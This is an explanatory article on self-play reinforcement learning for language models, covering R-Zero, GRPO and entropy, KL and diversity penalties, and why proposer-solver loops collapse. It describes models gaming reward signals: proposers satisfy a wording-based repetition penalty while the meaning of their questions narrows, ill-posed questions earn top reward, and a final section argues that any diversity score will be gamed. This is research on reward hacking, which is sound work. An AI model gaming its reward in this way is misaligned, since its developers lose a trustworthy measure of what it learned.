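# Can Diversity Signals Prevent Collapse in Reinforcement Learning and Self-Play?

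## Self-play training and the ways it collapses

Self-play trains an AI system on material that the system produces itself. It is best known from board games, where DeepMind's AlphaZero became stronger than any human player by playing against copies of itself. With language models, usually one model writes problems and another, often a copy of the first, learns by solving them. The first is called the proposer (or the challenger, questioner or conjecturer in some papers), and the second is called the solver.

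Training a model to reason with reinforcement learning normally requires large collections of questions with known answers. People must write and check these questions, which may become too easy as models improve. Self-play is attractive because a proposer can, in principle, keep generating sufficiently hard problems without people having to write them.

In practice, test scores tend to rise over the first few rounds (a round is one alternation of proposer training and solver training) and then level off or fall, often while the problems become repetitive or stop making sense. Many of the remedies researchers have tried since 2025 add a diversity signal, meaning any reward, penalty, filter or constraint meant to keep a model's outputs varied. Researchers don't yet know whether such a signal can stop the decline, or whether the proposer learns to satisfy the signal while the decline continues.

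### Reinforcement learning and GRPO

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It gives every possible next token a probability, and the software draws one. Reinforcement learning changes those probabilities by scoring the model's responses, then making the tokens of high-scoring responses more likely and those of low-scoring responses less likely. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) defines the state as the prompt plus the text so far, the action as the next token, and the policy as the model's rule for choosing it. For a maths problem, the score often arrives only after the last token: 1 if the final answer is right, 0 if it is wrong. A lucky guess then gets the same score as a sound derivation, because the score depends only on the final answer.

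Raw scores are a poor guide, because a 1 on an easy problem carries much less information than a 1 on a hard one. An older method, PPO, trains a second network to predict the score that a response should get, and reinforces whatever beats the prediction. Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which came out of the Chinese company DeepSeek, does without the second network. The model answers the same question several times and the group's own average serves as the prediction. For response *i* with reward *r*ᵢ, the advantage is

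*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose a model answers a question five times and three answers are right. The mean reward is 0.6 and the standard deviation is about 0.49. Each right answer gets an advantage of 0.4/0.49, or about +0.82, and each wrong one gets −0.6/0.49, or about −1.22. The update raises or lowers the probability of every token in a response according to that response's advantage.

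If all five answers are right, or all five are wrong, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the question. Much of the design of self-play follows from this, because a proposer is useful only if it writes questions that the solver sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that dividing by the standard deviation also makes the advantages larger when nearly all answers are right or nearly all are wrong, because the standard deviation is then small. If only one of five answers is right, it gets +2.0, more than twice what it would get if three of the five were right.

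GRPO also limits how far a single update can move the model, and its standard form adds a KL penalty, which grows as the model drifts from an earlier copy of itself. The penalty mildly slows narrowing, since the earlier copy usually spreads its probability more widely. *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) notes that many implementations set the penalty's weight to zero.

### One round of R-Zero

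Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025) built *R-Zero*, the proposer-solver loop that much of the later work extends or tries to repair. They start with two copies of one base model, such as Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model from Alibaba with four billion parameters. They prompt one copy, the proposer, to act as a setter of competition mathematics and write a new problem that fewer than 30% of advanced high-school students could solve. The prompt is the same every time, so any variety in the problems has to come from the proposer's weights and the randomness of sampling.

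A round begins with the proposer. While the solver stays frozen, the proposer writes a batch of questions and the solver answers each one *K* times (ten, in the experiments). The software sorts the answers into groups that agree, and *s* is the share of the largest group. If all ten answers agree, *s* is 1. Nobody checks whether the largest group is correct, so *s* measures agreement and nothing else. The proposer's reward for the question is

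min(*s*, 1 − *s*) − (size of the question's cluster) / (size of the batch)

The first term peaks at 0.5 when half the solver's answers agree and drops to zero when they all do. The second term is the repetition penalty, R-Zero's diversity signal. *R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) writes the reward this way. R-Zero's original reward doubles the first term, so the penalty counts half as much relative to difficulty, and the total never goes below zero.

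To find the clusters, Huang and colleagues compare every pair of questions in the batch using BLEU, a score from machine translation. BLEU counts the sequences of one to four words that two texts share and penalizes texts that are too short (*BLEUBERI*, 2025). They define the distance between two questions as one minus their BLEU score, and a standard clustering routine joins groups whose average distance is below 0.5.

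For example, the correct answer to "How many positive divisors does 360 have?" is 24. If the solver's ten attempts give 24 six times, 18 twice, and 20 and 12 once each, then *s* is 0.6 and the first term is 0.4. If 16 of the 128 questions in the batch, including this one, form a cluster of divisor questions, the penalty is 16/128, or 0.125, and the reward is 0.275 (0.675 in the original version). If the question were alone in its cluster, the penalty would be 1/128 and the reward about 0.39. If the cluster held half the batch, the penalty would be 0.5 and the reward −0.1 (+0.3 in the original version). GRPO compares the rewards of questions sampled together and makes the kinds of question with higher rewards more likely.

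The clustering compares wording rather than meaning. "How many positive divisors does 540 have?" has a BLEU score of about 0.64 against the question about 360, so the distance between them is 0.36, which is within the limit. "Find the number of factors of 360." means the same as the question about 360 but shares no words with it. Even the number doesn't match, because the software splits the text at spaces and leaves the full stop attached.

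After five training steps, the proposer is frozen in turn and writes 8,000 candidate questions. The solver answers each one ten times, and a gate admits a question to the training data only if between three and seven of its answers agree. The divisor question passes with six matching answers. Their answer, 24, becomes the pseudo-label, which training treats as correct. The solver then trains for fifteen steps. It answers each admitted question five times and earns a reward of 1 for each answer that matches the pseudo-label and 0 otherwise. With three matches out of five, the advantages are +0.82 for a match and −1.22 for a miss, as worked out above. The next round starts from the updated proposer and solver.

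If six of the ten attempts contained the same mistake and gave 18 as the answer, the proposer would still earn the same reward, the question would still pass the same gate, and the solver would train towards 18.

The loop works for a while. Huang and colleagues report that three rounds raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average on seven maths benchmarks by 6.49 points, with no human-written problems in the training. The repetition penalty seems to contribute a good part of that gain, since the maths average was 3.3 points lower when they removed it. This is only one comparison on one model, but it is a fair reason to take diversity signals seriously. The same model's score dropped in the fourth round, with the penalty still in place.

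### Checking answers by running code

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), the other design that most later papers compare against, does not use a vote. A single model plays both proposer and solver, and its tasks are based on small Python programs. Each task consists of a program, an input and an output, with one of the three missing. In the simplest type, the proposer writes a program and an input, and the solver must predict the output. A Python executor runs the program to get the correct answer, and programs that crash are not used as tasks. In the other types, the solver must find an input that yields a given output, or reconstruct a program from examples of what it does.

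The executor supplies true answers, so the proposer's reward can depend on how often the solver is right instead of how often its answers agree with each other. The reward is one minus the solver's average success rate, or zero if the solver always or never succeeds. A task that the solver gets right once in ten tries gives a reward of 0.9, while R-Zero's reward is highest when the solver's answers split evenly. Zhao and colleagues define the reward without a repetition penalty. To encourage variety, they show the proposer some of its own past tasks in the prompt and ask for something different.

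The executor matters more than it may seem. When Huang and colleagues used one model for both roles in R-Zero, still labelling answers by majority vote, the maths average peaked at 47.31 in the first round and fell to 43.89 by the fourth. Even at the start, only 63.4% of the pseudo-labels were right, against 71.0% with two separate models. They suspect that a model becomes overconfident when it answers its own questions. An executor avoids this problem because its checks don't depend on the model's confidence. But it can be used only where a program can check the answer, and it doesn't ensure that the tasks are varied, since a thousand near-copies of one sorting exercise would all run without error.

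### Four things called collapse

Papers on self-play use "collapse" for at least four different failures, and a remedy for one may not fix the others.

The solver's answers can narrow. Asked the same question many times, the solver produces nearly the same response each time. Researchers track this with entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads its probability over possible outputs, or with embeddings, lists of numbers that represent texts so that software can compute how similar two texts are. Narrow answers can go with high accuracy. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, sampled sixteen responses per prompt from successive versions of the open model Olmo 3. One version kept only 36% of the base model's diversity on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and got 92% of the problems right. (That version had learned from the written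 reasoning of two other models, so this is not a self-play result.)

Some loss of diversity is harmless because the model is only making fewer mistakes. For example, a model that used to give five different wrong answers and now gives the right one has become less varied. Karouzos and colleagues separate this from other diversity loss by also measuring diversity among correct responses only. On a test of following instructions, 83.4% of the lost diversity was also missing among the correct responses, compared with 38% on a set of short programming tasks. A drop in total diversity is therefore weak evidence of harm without this second measurement.

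The definition of *s* implies that narrow answers also change which questions R-Zero trains on. As the solver's answers to a question converge, whether on the truth or on a shared error, *s* goes to 1. The question then brings the proposer no reward and drops out of the training data. The proposer gets more reward for questions that still split the solver's answers, which can include questions with no definite answer.

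The proposer's questions can narrow too. In *Questioning the Questions*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) took 200 questions from R-Zero's filtered training data in the fifth round and used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to group them by mathematical structure. The three most common types made up 59.5% of the sample. This can happen even if every question is sound. For example, a proposer could generate endless questions about how many divisors a number has, each with a definite answer that a good solver will find. The solver's answers need not narrow either, since a hard question of a familiar type can still produce a variety of attempts. But the solver loses practice at other types of question, and that may take several rounds to affect a test score.

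In a different failure, the questions lose validity. A question is invalid if it has no definite answer, because a condition is missing, a term is ambiguous or the assumptions contradict each other. An example is "A rectangle has perimeter 20. What is its area?" If the solver assumes a square in half its attempts and answers 25, and answers 24, 21 or 16 in the rest, then *s* is 0.5. The question gets the largest possible difficulty reward and passes the gate into the training data with 25 as its pseudo-label. Huang and colleagues expected the gate to improve quality because very low agreement is often a sign of a badly posed question. The gate does remove questions on which the answers scatter completely, but it keeps invalid questions like this one, on which half the answers agree.

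A repetition penalty gives the proposer no reason to avoid invalid questions, because these can be varied too, with ill-posed problems in every branch of mathematics. *Questioning the Questions* found that the valid share of the proposer's questions fell from 76.5% to 39.5% over five rounds of R-Zero. The judge was again GPT-5.6 Sol, which graded 200 questions per round. The exact figures therefore depend on how one model classifies questions, but a fall of that size is hard to attribute to the grader.

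A wrong pseudo-label on a valid question is a different fault from a question that has no answer, though the two are easy to confuse in the data. For example, if the solver's majority answer is that 360 has 18 divisors, the question is valid but the label is wrong, since 360 has 24. Published figures for pseudo-label accuracy usually mix the two faults, because any label on an unanswerable question is wrong.

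Finally, the solver's accuracy can fall on benchmark problems from outside the loop. Users of the model would notice this loss, which can come long after the training data has degraded. Huang and colleagues tracked both test accuracy and label accuracy for Qwen3-4B-Base, using Google's Gemini to check the labels.

| Round | Average on maths benchmarks | Correct pseudo-labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.06 | 71.0% |
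| 2 | 48.44 | 56.2% |
| 3 | 49.12 | 48.8% |
| 4 | 46.52 | 42.2% |

Label accuracy fell by 22 points between the first round and the third, when more than half of the labels were wrong according to Gemini. Over the same rounds, the solver's score rose by one point to its peak. The solver may have improved partly because GRPO only needs labels that tend in the right direction, and partly because practice at writing out a solution helps even when the target answer is wrong. The experiment does not separate these explanations.

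Decline does not begin at a fixed level of label quality either. A model with 0.6 billion parameters began to lose accuracy after the first round, when 70.6% of its labels were correct, while the four-billion-parameter model was still improving at 48.8%. Huang and colleagues conclude that wrong labels cannot be the only cause and suggest that a loss of diversity may be another. This is reasonable, but they do not test it.

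Accuracy might also fall while the questions stay varied and valid. If the proposer keeps moving to new kinds of questions, the solver may lose skills that it no longer practises. *R-Diverse* guards against this by mixing questions from earlier rounds into the solver's training data, up to 30% of the total. A diversity score can therefore rise during any of the other failures, including a drop in benchmark accuracy.

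### Preventing, delaying and masking

A diversity signal prevents collapse if, throughout training, the solver's correct answers and the proposer's questions stay varied and the solver keeps its accuracy on problems from outside the loop. The validity of the training data matters through its effect on that accuracy, so a loop could tolerate some nonsense in the data, as R-Zero did for three rounds, if the solver kept solving real problems.

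A signal delays collapse if the decline still comes, but later. Model size shows this pattern, although it is not a diversity signal. In the R-Zero experiments, the 0.6-billion-parameter model peaked after one round and the four-billion-parameter model after three. Anyone who had stopped the larger model's run after the third round would have seen only improvement. Huang and colleagues concluded that a larger model delays the decline without preventing it. R-Zero's repetition penalty was active throughout these runs, but scores still fell, and later studies that ran R-Zero for five and ten rounds also found the decline. On this evidence, the penalty delays collapse at best.

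A diversity signal can hide collapse when the variety it measures holds up but other kinds of variety decline. *R-Diverse* reports that this happened in R-Zero. The repetition penalty fell steadily during training, which seemed to show that the questions were becoming more varied. Over the same period, new questions increasingly resembled those from earlier rounds, and questions within a round needed increasingly similar solutions. The finding about solutions depends on Li and He's own similarity measure, which compares programs that solve the questions instead of the questions' wording. The resemblance to earlier rounds is simpler to explain, because R-Zero compares questions only within a batch, so a proposer can return to the last round's topics without penalty.

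Varied wording can mask a loss of diversity in meaning even without hacking, which is raising a measured score without the quality that the score was meant to track. This happened in the Olmo 3 models, whose training did not reward diversity. On a creative-writing test, Karouzos and colleagues found that an index of varied wording rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in the final reasoning model, while diversity of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A self-play loop adds pressure in the same direction because it rewards the proposer for low overlap in wording, and "Find the number of factors of 360." already has no such overlap.

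## How a diversity term changes what training converges to

Reinforcement learning moves a model towards the distribution of answers that earns the most reward, called the optimum. If a diversity term shifts the optimum to a more varied distribution, training can settle there without collapsing. If the optimum stays the same, the term can only slow the model's approach to it, and a long enough run will still collapse.

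In small cases, algebra shows which of these happens. Most of the theory and the experiments that test it concern a solver that trains on a fixed set of problems with known answers, a setup called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The algebra also applies to a proposer if kinds of question replace answers, though in self-play the rewards also change as the solver learns.

### Why equally correct answers drift apart

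Suppose a problem has two valid solution methods, A and B, and the checker gives 1 for any right answer. A model that uses only A scores as well as a model that uses both equally. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) proves more generally that every distribution that puts all its probability on correct answers is optimal under this reward, however narrow or broad it is. The plain reward therefore neither requires nor discourages collapse.

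Sampling breaks the tie. GRPO gives every correct response in a group the same advantage, so an answer that appears more often gets more total reinforcement. If the model uses A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.2, and fails otherwise, a group of ten responses contains on average six As and two Bs, and A gets three times as much reinforcement as B. The gap widens, and the next group contains even more As. Lochab and colleagues show that the logarithm of the ratio between two correct answers' probabilities grows, on average, in proportion to the difference between those probabilities. Once B's probability is far below one in ten, most groups contain no B. B then gets no reinforcement, and it loses probability whenever A gains some.

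The effect appears in a toy model with three correct outputs, which is small enough to read off every probability during training. Even when all outputs started out equally likely, whichever correct output happened to come up more often early on took over. This narrowing requires some wrong answers in the group, because the advantages are all zero when every answer is right. So on this account, it happens while the model is still learning a problem and stops once the model has mastered it.

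Something similar happens in full-sized models. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (Jin, Gao et al., 2025) found that entropy falls during RLVR, and that a steeper fall is associated with worse calibration, meaning that a model's confidence matches its accuracy less closely.

It is less clear how much variety reinforcement learning removes. Karouzos and colleagues found that Olmo 3 models trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base model kept 93% of its diversity of meaning, averaged over fifteen tasks. In another line of models, learning from other models' written reasoning removed 62% before reinforcement learning began. But the models that kept their diversity solved only 49% to 61% of GSM8K problems on a single attempt, compared with 56% for the base model, so they may have stayed varied because training didn't change them much.

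### Adding an entropy bonus

The most direct remedy is to pay the model for being uncertain. Let *p* be the probability of answer A and 1 − *p* the probability of answer B, let A's reward exceed B's by *d*, and let *b* be the weight on entropy. Leaving out a constant, training then maximises

*p* · *d* + *b* · [−*p* ln *p* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*)]

The slope of this expression in *p* is *d* − *b* ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which falls steadily as *p* rises, so there is exactly one peak. Setting the slope to zero gives ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *d*/*b*, or

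*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*d*/*b*))

Without the bonus, even a slight advantage for A puts the optimum at *p* = 1. With *d* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.1, the optimum is 0.73, so B is chosen 27% of the time. With *b* = 0.01, the optimum is 0.99995, and B is chosen about once in 22,000 times.

The bonus moves the optimum in both cases, but only the larger weight keeps a useful amount of variety. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) presents a proof that entropy and KL terms prevent collapse because every answer keeps a nonzero probability. The mathematics is correct, but a probability of 1 in 22,000 is also nonzero. At that rate, B would appear in about one of every 2,750 groups of eight responses, so training would rarely have a B to reinforce.

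When the two answers earn the same reward, *d* is zero and the optimum is *p* = 0.5 for any positive weight on the entropy bonus. The bonus therefore makes an even split between correct answers optimal, whereas the plain reward is the same for every split.

Unfortunately, it also spreads probability over wrong answers. Suppose a problem has three right answers worth 1 and a million wrong ones worth 0. With *b* = 0.1, each right answer is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely as each wrong one, but there are so many wrong ones that together they take 94% of the probability. With *b* = 0.05, their share falls below 0.1%. A long response can go wrong in far more than a million ways, so a bonus on the entropy of whole responses has to be small. (In practice, the bonus usually applies to the choice of each token, which makes the exact threshold hard to predict.)

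Lochab and colleagues state that for any small enough weight, the optimum spreads probability evenly over the right answers and gives none to the wrong ones. This is true only in the limit as the weight goes to zero, because wrong answers keep some probability at any positive weight. Their remedy avoids the problem by encouraging evenness among the correct responses only. It keeps GRPO's total push towards correct responses but gives more of it to the rarer ones. They tested it on three models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and five maths benchmarks. In the best cases, it raised the chance of at least one success in 64 attempts by 10 percentage points and the variety of equations among correct responses by 45%, while accuracy on a single attempt stayed competitive.

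Removing the bonus also moves the optimum back. In *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained the open model Qwen3-8B three times: with plain GRPO, with an entropy term of weight 0.01 in the training objective, and with the same term in the reward. After 500 steps, they removed the terms and trained all three for another 500. Both bonuses had raised entropy, but without them the runs returned to the path of the plain one and ended no more accurate. The experiment covers a single model and doesn't test a permanent bonus.

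The same researchers also raised accuracy without raising entropy. Their method divides one unit of reward equally among the correct responses to each problem. If one response out of eight is right, it gets the whole unit, and if seven are right, they get a seventh each, so easy problems stop producing large updates. Adding this to GRPO on Qwen3-8B raised the average over five benchmarks from 59.87% to 66.53%. Entropy mostly went down across the six training methods they tried it on. This is fairly good evidence that low entropy isn't always the cause of a plateau in accuracy, though the two often occur together.

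### Staying close to a reference model

The reference model in GRPO's KL penalty is an earlier copy of the model, usually the one from which training started. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* shows that subtracting the KL penalty is the same as adding an entropy bonus plus the average log-probability that the reference model assigns to the answers. The entropy bonus favours an even spread over answers, while the second term favours answers to which the reference model already gave high probability. If the reference model assigns every answer the same probability, the second term is a constant and only the entropy bonus remains, as *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) points out.

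Let *q* be the reference model's probability for answer A, and let *b* now be the weight on the KL penalty. The slope becomes *d* − *b*[ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) − ln(*q*/(1 − *q*))], and setting it to zero gives

*p*/(1 − *p*) = *q*/(1 − *q*) × exp(*d*/*b*)

So the odds at the optimum are the reference model's odds, multiplied by a factor that depends on the reward difference.

With any number of answers, the optimum gives answer *y* the probability π\*(*y*) = ρ(*y*) exp(*r*(*y*)/*b*)/*Z*, where ρ is the reference model, *r* is the reward and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to one. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) proves this by showing that, for any distribution π, the reward minus the penalty equals *b* ln *Z* − *b* · KL(π‖π\*). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the KL divergence is zero when π equals π\* and positive otherwise, so π\* is the only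 optimum.

If A and B earn equal rewards, exp(*d*/*b*) is 1, so the optimum keeps the reference model's odds whatever the penalty's weight. The penalty can therefore preserve the reference model's variety but can't add to it. For example, a proposer that starts out writing nine algebra questions for every geometry question will still have that 9:1 ratio at the optimum, even if geometry questions are just as useful.

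The odds between two answers change exponentially with the difference in their rewards. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that with the low KL weights in common use, the optimum itself is concentrated on few answers. Their project page gives 0.001 as an example. At that weight, a reward difference of 0.1 multiplies the odds by e¹⁰⁰, or about 3 × 10⁴³. Collapse would then result from optimising the objective correctly, and a better optimiser would only reach it sooner.

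Two valid methods can earn different average rewards if one leads to correct answers more often. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (Huang, Xu and Li, 2026) treats each method as a single choice with a fixed average reward. It proves that a KL penalty can't stop one method from taking almost all the probability once the reward gap *d* is large enough relative to the penalty's weight *b*. For two methods that start out equally likely, the formula above puts A at 99% when *d*/*b* reaches about 4.6. If responses that use A are right 90% of the time and responses that use B are right 80% of the time, the gap is 0.1, so a weight of 0.02 gives a ratio of 5, which is above that threshold.

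The optimum is different if the model chooses between whole responses, each either right or wrong. With a very small weight, it drops the wrong responses and keeps the right ones in their original proportions. If the reference model used A and B equally often, the right responses are split 0.45 to 0.40, or 53% for A and 47% for B. Which of the two results applies depends on whether the model can learn to use B without mistakes. If it can, the gap in success rates closes and both methods remain in use, but if B keeps failing more often, training moves to A. The proof assumes that the gap doesn't close, and this is the assumption most worth testing.

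The experiments by Huang, Xu and Li support the pessimistic view. On the 2026 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition, accuracy rose and then dropped abruptly under GRPO and two of its variants. The same happened when they added a KL penalty or a penalty based on a related measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence. They saw this in both Qwen and Phi models. On GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the models' methods could narrow without accuracy dropping. Huang, Xu and Li attribute this to each question having only four possible answers.

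They then tried a penalty that compares how much more probable each method's correct responses have become since training began, and holds back the methods that have gained most. With this penalty, Qwen3-4B reached 56.7% on the AIME problems, against 43.3% for the best of the other approaches, and its accuracy didn't collapse. They also prompted the model with four solution methods per problem during training, but the prompts alone brought little or no improvement. The penalty is lowest when all methods have gained equally, so it too preserves their starting proportions rather than evening them out.

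In self-play, the result also depends on which copy of the model serves as the reference. If the latest model becomes the reference at the start of each round, the factor exp(*d*/*b*) applies again every round. With *d* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.1, and assuming that each round reaches its optimum, A goes from 50% to 73% after one round, 88% after two, 95% after three and 99.995% after ten. The penalty only delays the collapse in this case, whereas with a fixed reference it would have held A at 73%.

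A weaker push towards high-reward answers doesn't guarantee a better result either. In another experiment, Jia and colleagues changed the rewards and the KL weight together, so that *d*/*b* was 5,000, 2,000 or 200. Runs with lower ratios took longer to level off, as the theory suggests, but also ended with lower accuracy.

### Choosing a different optimum

The KL divergence isn't symmetric. GRPO's penalty averages over the model's current answers, so an answer the model has dropped hardly counts. The forward KL divergence averages over the reference model's answers, and grows without limit as the model's probability of giving any one of them approaches zero. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) proposes penalties of this second type for RLVR and compares their effect to replaying old experience, because the model is continually tested on responses it used to give.

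The two-answer case shows how much this can matter. The table gives B's share at the optimum when, as before, A's reward is 0.1 higher than B's and the reference model is evenly split between them.

| Weight on the penalty | B's share with GRPO's KL penalty | B's share with a forward KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 27% | 29% |
| 0.01 | 0.005% | 4.8% |
| 0.001 | effectively 0 | 0.5% |

With GRPO's penalty, B's share shrinks exponentially as the weight decreases. With the forward penalty, it shrinks roughly in proportion to the weight, so B still turns up in samples at moderate weights. At a weight of 0.001, B is rare with either penalty, which fits the warning from GX-Chen and colleagues that a forward KL penalty doesn't guarantee broad coverage. When rewards are equal, both penalties leave a 9:1 preference unchanged.

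Another option is to specify the distribution that the model should end up with. *FlowRL* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes its method as matching a distribution of rewards instead of maximising reward. It starts with a target where an answer's probability is proportional to exp(15*r*), which makes all correct answers equally likely because they have the same reward. For training on long responses, however, it multiplies this target by the reference model's probability, ρ(*y*). The result, ρ(*y*) exp(15*r*)/*Z*, is exactly the optimum under a KL penalty with a weight of 1/15.

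A small network estimates *Z*, and training minimises the square of ln *Z* + ln π(*y*) − 15*r* − ln ρ(*y*), which is zero when the model matches the target. The final version also divides the log-probabilities by the length of the response. If two correct responses of the same length have probabilities in a 9:1 ratio under the reference model, they have the same ratio under the target.

Zhu and colleagues report more varied responses and an average improvement of 10.0% over GRPO on maths benchmarks. These are good results, but the target does not make correct answers equally likely, so that cannot be the reason for them.

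Making the answers equally likely requires changing the reward. If the reference model favors a common answer over a rare one by 9:1, the rare answer's reward must be higher by *b* ln 9, which is 0.022 when *b* is 0.01. GX-Chen and colleagues use this in Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation, which gives good answers that are unlikely under the reference model just enough extra reward to offset their lower probability. They report more diversity with no loss of quality, both in language models and in a model that designs molecules. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* gives a similar worked example, in which a reward that offsets the reference model's probabilities makes the optimum match a chosen target exactly. Training with a KL penalty can therefore avoid collapse if the reward is designed to account for the penalty.

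The bonus has to be the right size, though. A fixed bonus of 0.1 instead of 0.022 would make the rare answer about 2,400 times as likely as the common one, so the model would be as narrow as before but concentrated on a different answer.

A bonus that shrinks as an answer becomes more common avoids this problem. R-Zero's repetition penalty is of this type, because it equals the share of the batch that a question's cluster takes up. Suppose there are two clusters, with shares *p* and 1 − *p*, and questions in the first have a difficulty reward that is higher by *d*. If *c* is the weight on the penalty, the two kinds of question earn the same total reward when *d* = *c*(2*p* − 1), or

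*p* = 1/2 + *d*/(2*c*)

With *d* = 0.1 and *c* = 1, the balance is at 55%. If the first cluster grows beyond this, its questions earn less than the others and it shrinks again. The balance exists only if *c* is larger than *d*; otherwise the first cluster takes over completely.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a related correction that divides each outcome's reward by its current probability. Two outcomes are then in balance when their probabilities are proportional to their rewards. For example, rewards of 1 and 0.9 give probabilities of about 53% and 47%, without a KL penalty.

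On this calculation, R-Zero's penalty moves the optimum, but only towards varied wording, because wording is all the clustering compares. The variety of mathematical content can still collapse, so the shift is compatible with the fall in R-Zero's scores.

### Potential-based reward shaping

Some bonuses leave the optimum alone by design. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that it is safe to add a bonus at each step if it has a particular form. Choose any function Φ, called a potential, that assigns a number to each state, which for a language model is the prompt plus the text so far. When the model moves from state *s* to state *s*′, add

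*F*(*s*, *s*′) = γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

where γ is the factor by which later rewards count for less. It is often 1 for language models.

The proof works because the bonuses cancel. Suppose Φ measures how unusual the text is so far, and that it goes from 0 at the prompt to 0.3, then to 0.7, and back to 0 when the response ends. The bonuses are +0.3, +0.4 and −0.7, which add up to zero. Φ may take different values during another response, but the bonuses still add up to zero. Each response therefore keeps its original total reward, and the optimal policies stay the same.

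The early bonuses can still help a model explore and find good answers, since they reward a promising step long before the final score. But if always using method A was optimal without the bonuses, it is still optimal with them, so shaping alone can't select a varied optimum.

These bonuses have no effect if training uses only each response's total reward, as basic GRPO does, because they add the same amount to every response and subtracting the group's average removes it.

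The cancellation also requires the potential to be the same at the end of every response. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning*, invoke the theorem for a diversity reward, but, ignoring the discount, their bonuses add up to the finished response's diversity score. This total is an ordinary diversity bonus, so it can change which responses are best.

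### How GRPO's normalisation changes a diversity term

The calculations so far assume that training maximises the reward. GRPO instead updates the model with advantages, which it computes by subtracting the group's mean reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Each of these steps can change the effect of a diversity term.

Subtracting the group's mean reward cancels any reward term that is the same for the whole group. Suppose a proposer writes four questions with difficulty rewards of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and all four are equally similar to old questions in a novelty memory (a store of earlier problems, like the one in *R-Diverse*), so each loses 0.05. The mean also drops by 0.05 and the standard deviation doesn't change, so the four advantages are the same as they would be without the memory. The penalty would appear in the logged rewards but wouldn't push the proposer towards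 new questions.

A larger penalty can make this worse. If the memory penalty subtracts 0.5 from each question's reward and rewards can't go below zero, as in the original R-Zero, all four rewards become zero. The advantages are also zero, so the proposer loses even its incentive to write questions of the right difficulty.

The memory only has an effect when the questions in a group differ in novelty. If four questions are equally difficult and the memory subtracts 0.5 from the rewards of three of them, the new one gets an advantage of +1.73 and the familiar ones get −0.58 each. This strongly favors the new question, but only if the proposer happens to produce one. A proposer that has already narrowed to one kind of question rarely does, so a memory is better at slowing a collapse early than at reversing it later.

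Dividing by the standard deviation has a different effect. Suppose a solver gives four correct responses, so that each has a reward of 1 for correctness, and a diversity bonus adds 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 times some weight *w*. The mean bonus is 0.5*w* and the standard deviation is about 0.224*w*. The advantages are

−0.3*w*/0.224*w*, −0.1*w*/0.224*w*, 0.1*w*/0.224*w* and 0.3*w*/0.224*w*

or about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. The weight has cancelled. A designer who sets *w* to 0.001 to keep the bonus in the background gets the same updates on these problems as one who sets it to 1. In a group with two right and two wrong answers and no bonus, a wrong answer gets −1. So training pushes down the least unusual of the four correct responses harder than it would push down a wrong answer in that group.

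Many implementations add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, which limits this effect. With a constant of 0.0001, a weight of 0.01 still gives a top advantage of 1.28. The top advantage falls to about 0.25 only when the weight is also 0.0001.

Now suppose that *w* = 0.1 and the response with the largest bonus is wrong. The rewards are 1.02, 1.04, 1.06 and 0.08, and the advantages are about 0.53, 0.58, 0.63 and −1.73. The advantages now depend mostly on correctness, and the bonus makes only small differences between the correct responses.

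The bonus therefore has more influence as the solver improves, because more groups consist only of correct answers. The model would otherwise learn nothing from these groups, so the bonus can favour rarer correct methods there without competing with correctness. But any error in the diversity score is amplified just as much. If four correct responses differ only in trivial wording and have diversity scores of 0.500, 0.501, 0.502 and 0.503, their advantages are again −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Unless the bonus is limited to correct answers, the same happens in groups where every answer is wrong, and the model learns to give more unusual wrong answers.

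For this reason, *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) removes the division by the standard deviation. The four bonuses in the example would then give advantages from −0.3*w* to 0.3*w*, so a small weight would have a small effect. The paper also multiplies the diversity score by the quality score instead of adding it, so a wrong answer with a quality of 0 gets no reward for being unusual.

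In one experiment, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained on general requests and then tested on how many answers with distinct meanings it gave to the same prompt. The average was 5.28 before training, 2.08 after ordinary GRPO and 5.49 after training with a diversity score, which also produced answers judged to be better than GRPO's. The classifier that supplied the diversity score was trained on human labels from the same benchmark used to count distinct answers, so the count isn't a fully independent test. This overlap is less likely to explain the gain in quality, which was measured on other benchmarks by other judges.

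## The case that any diversity score will be gamed

A diversity term can favour only the kind of variety it measures, and no measure covers every kind. A sceptic could therefore argue that a model trained on any diversity score will eventually raise the score without becoming more varied in the way that matters.

### Why a score is easier to raise than variety

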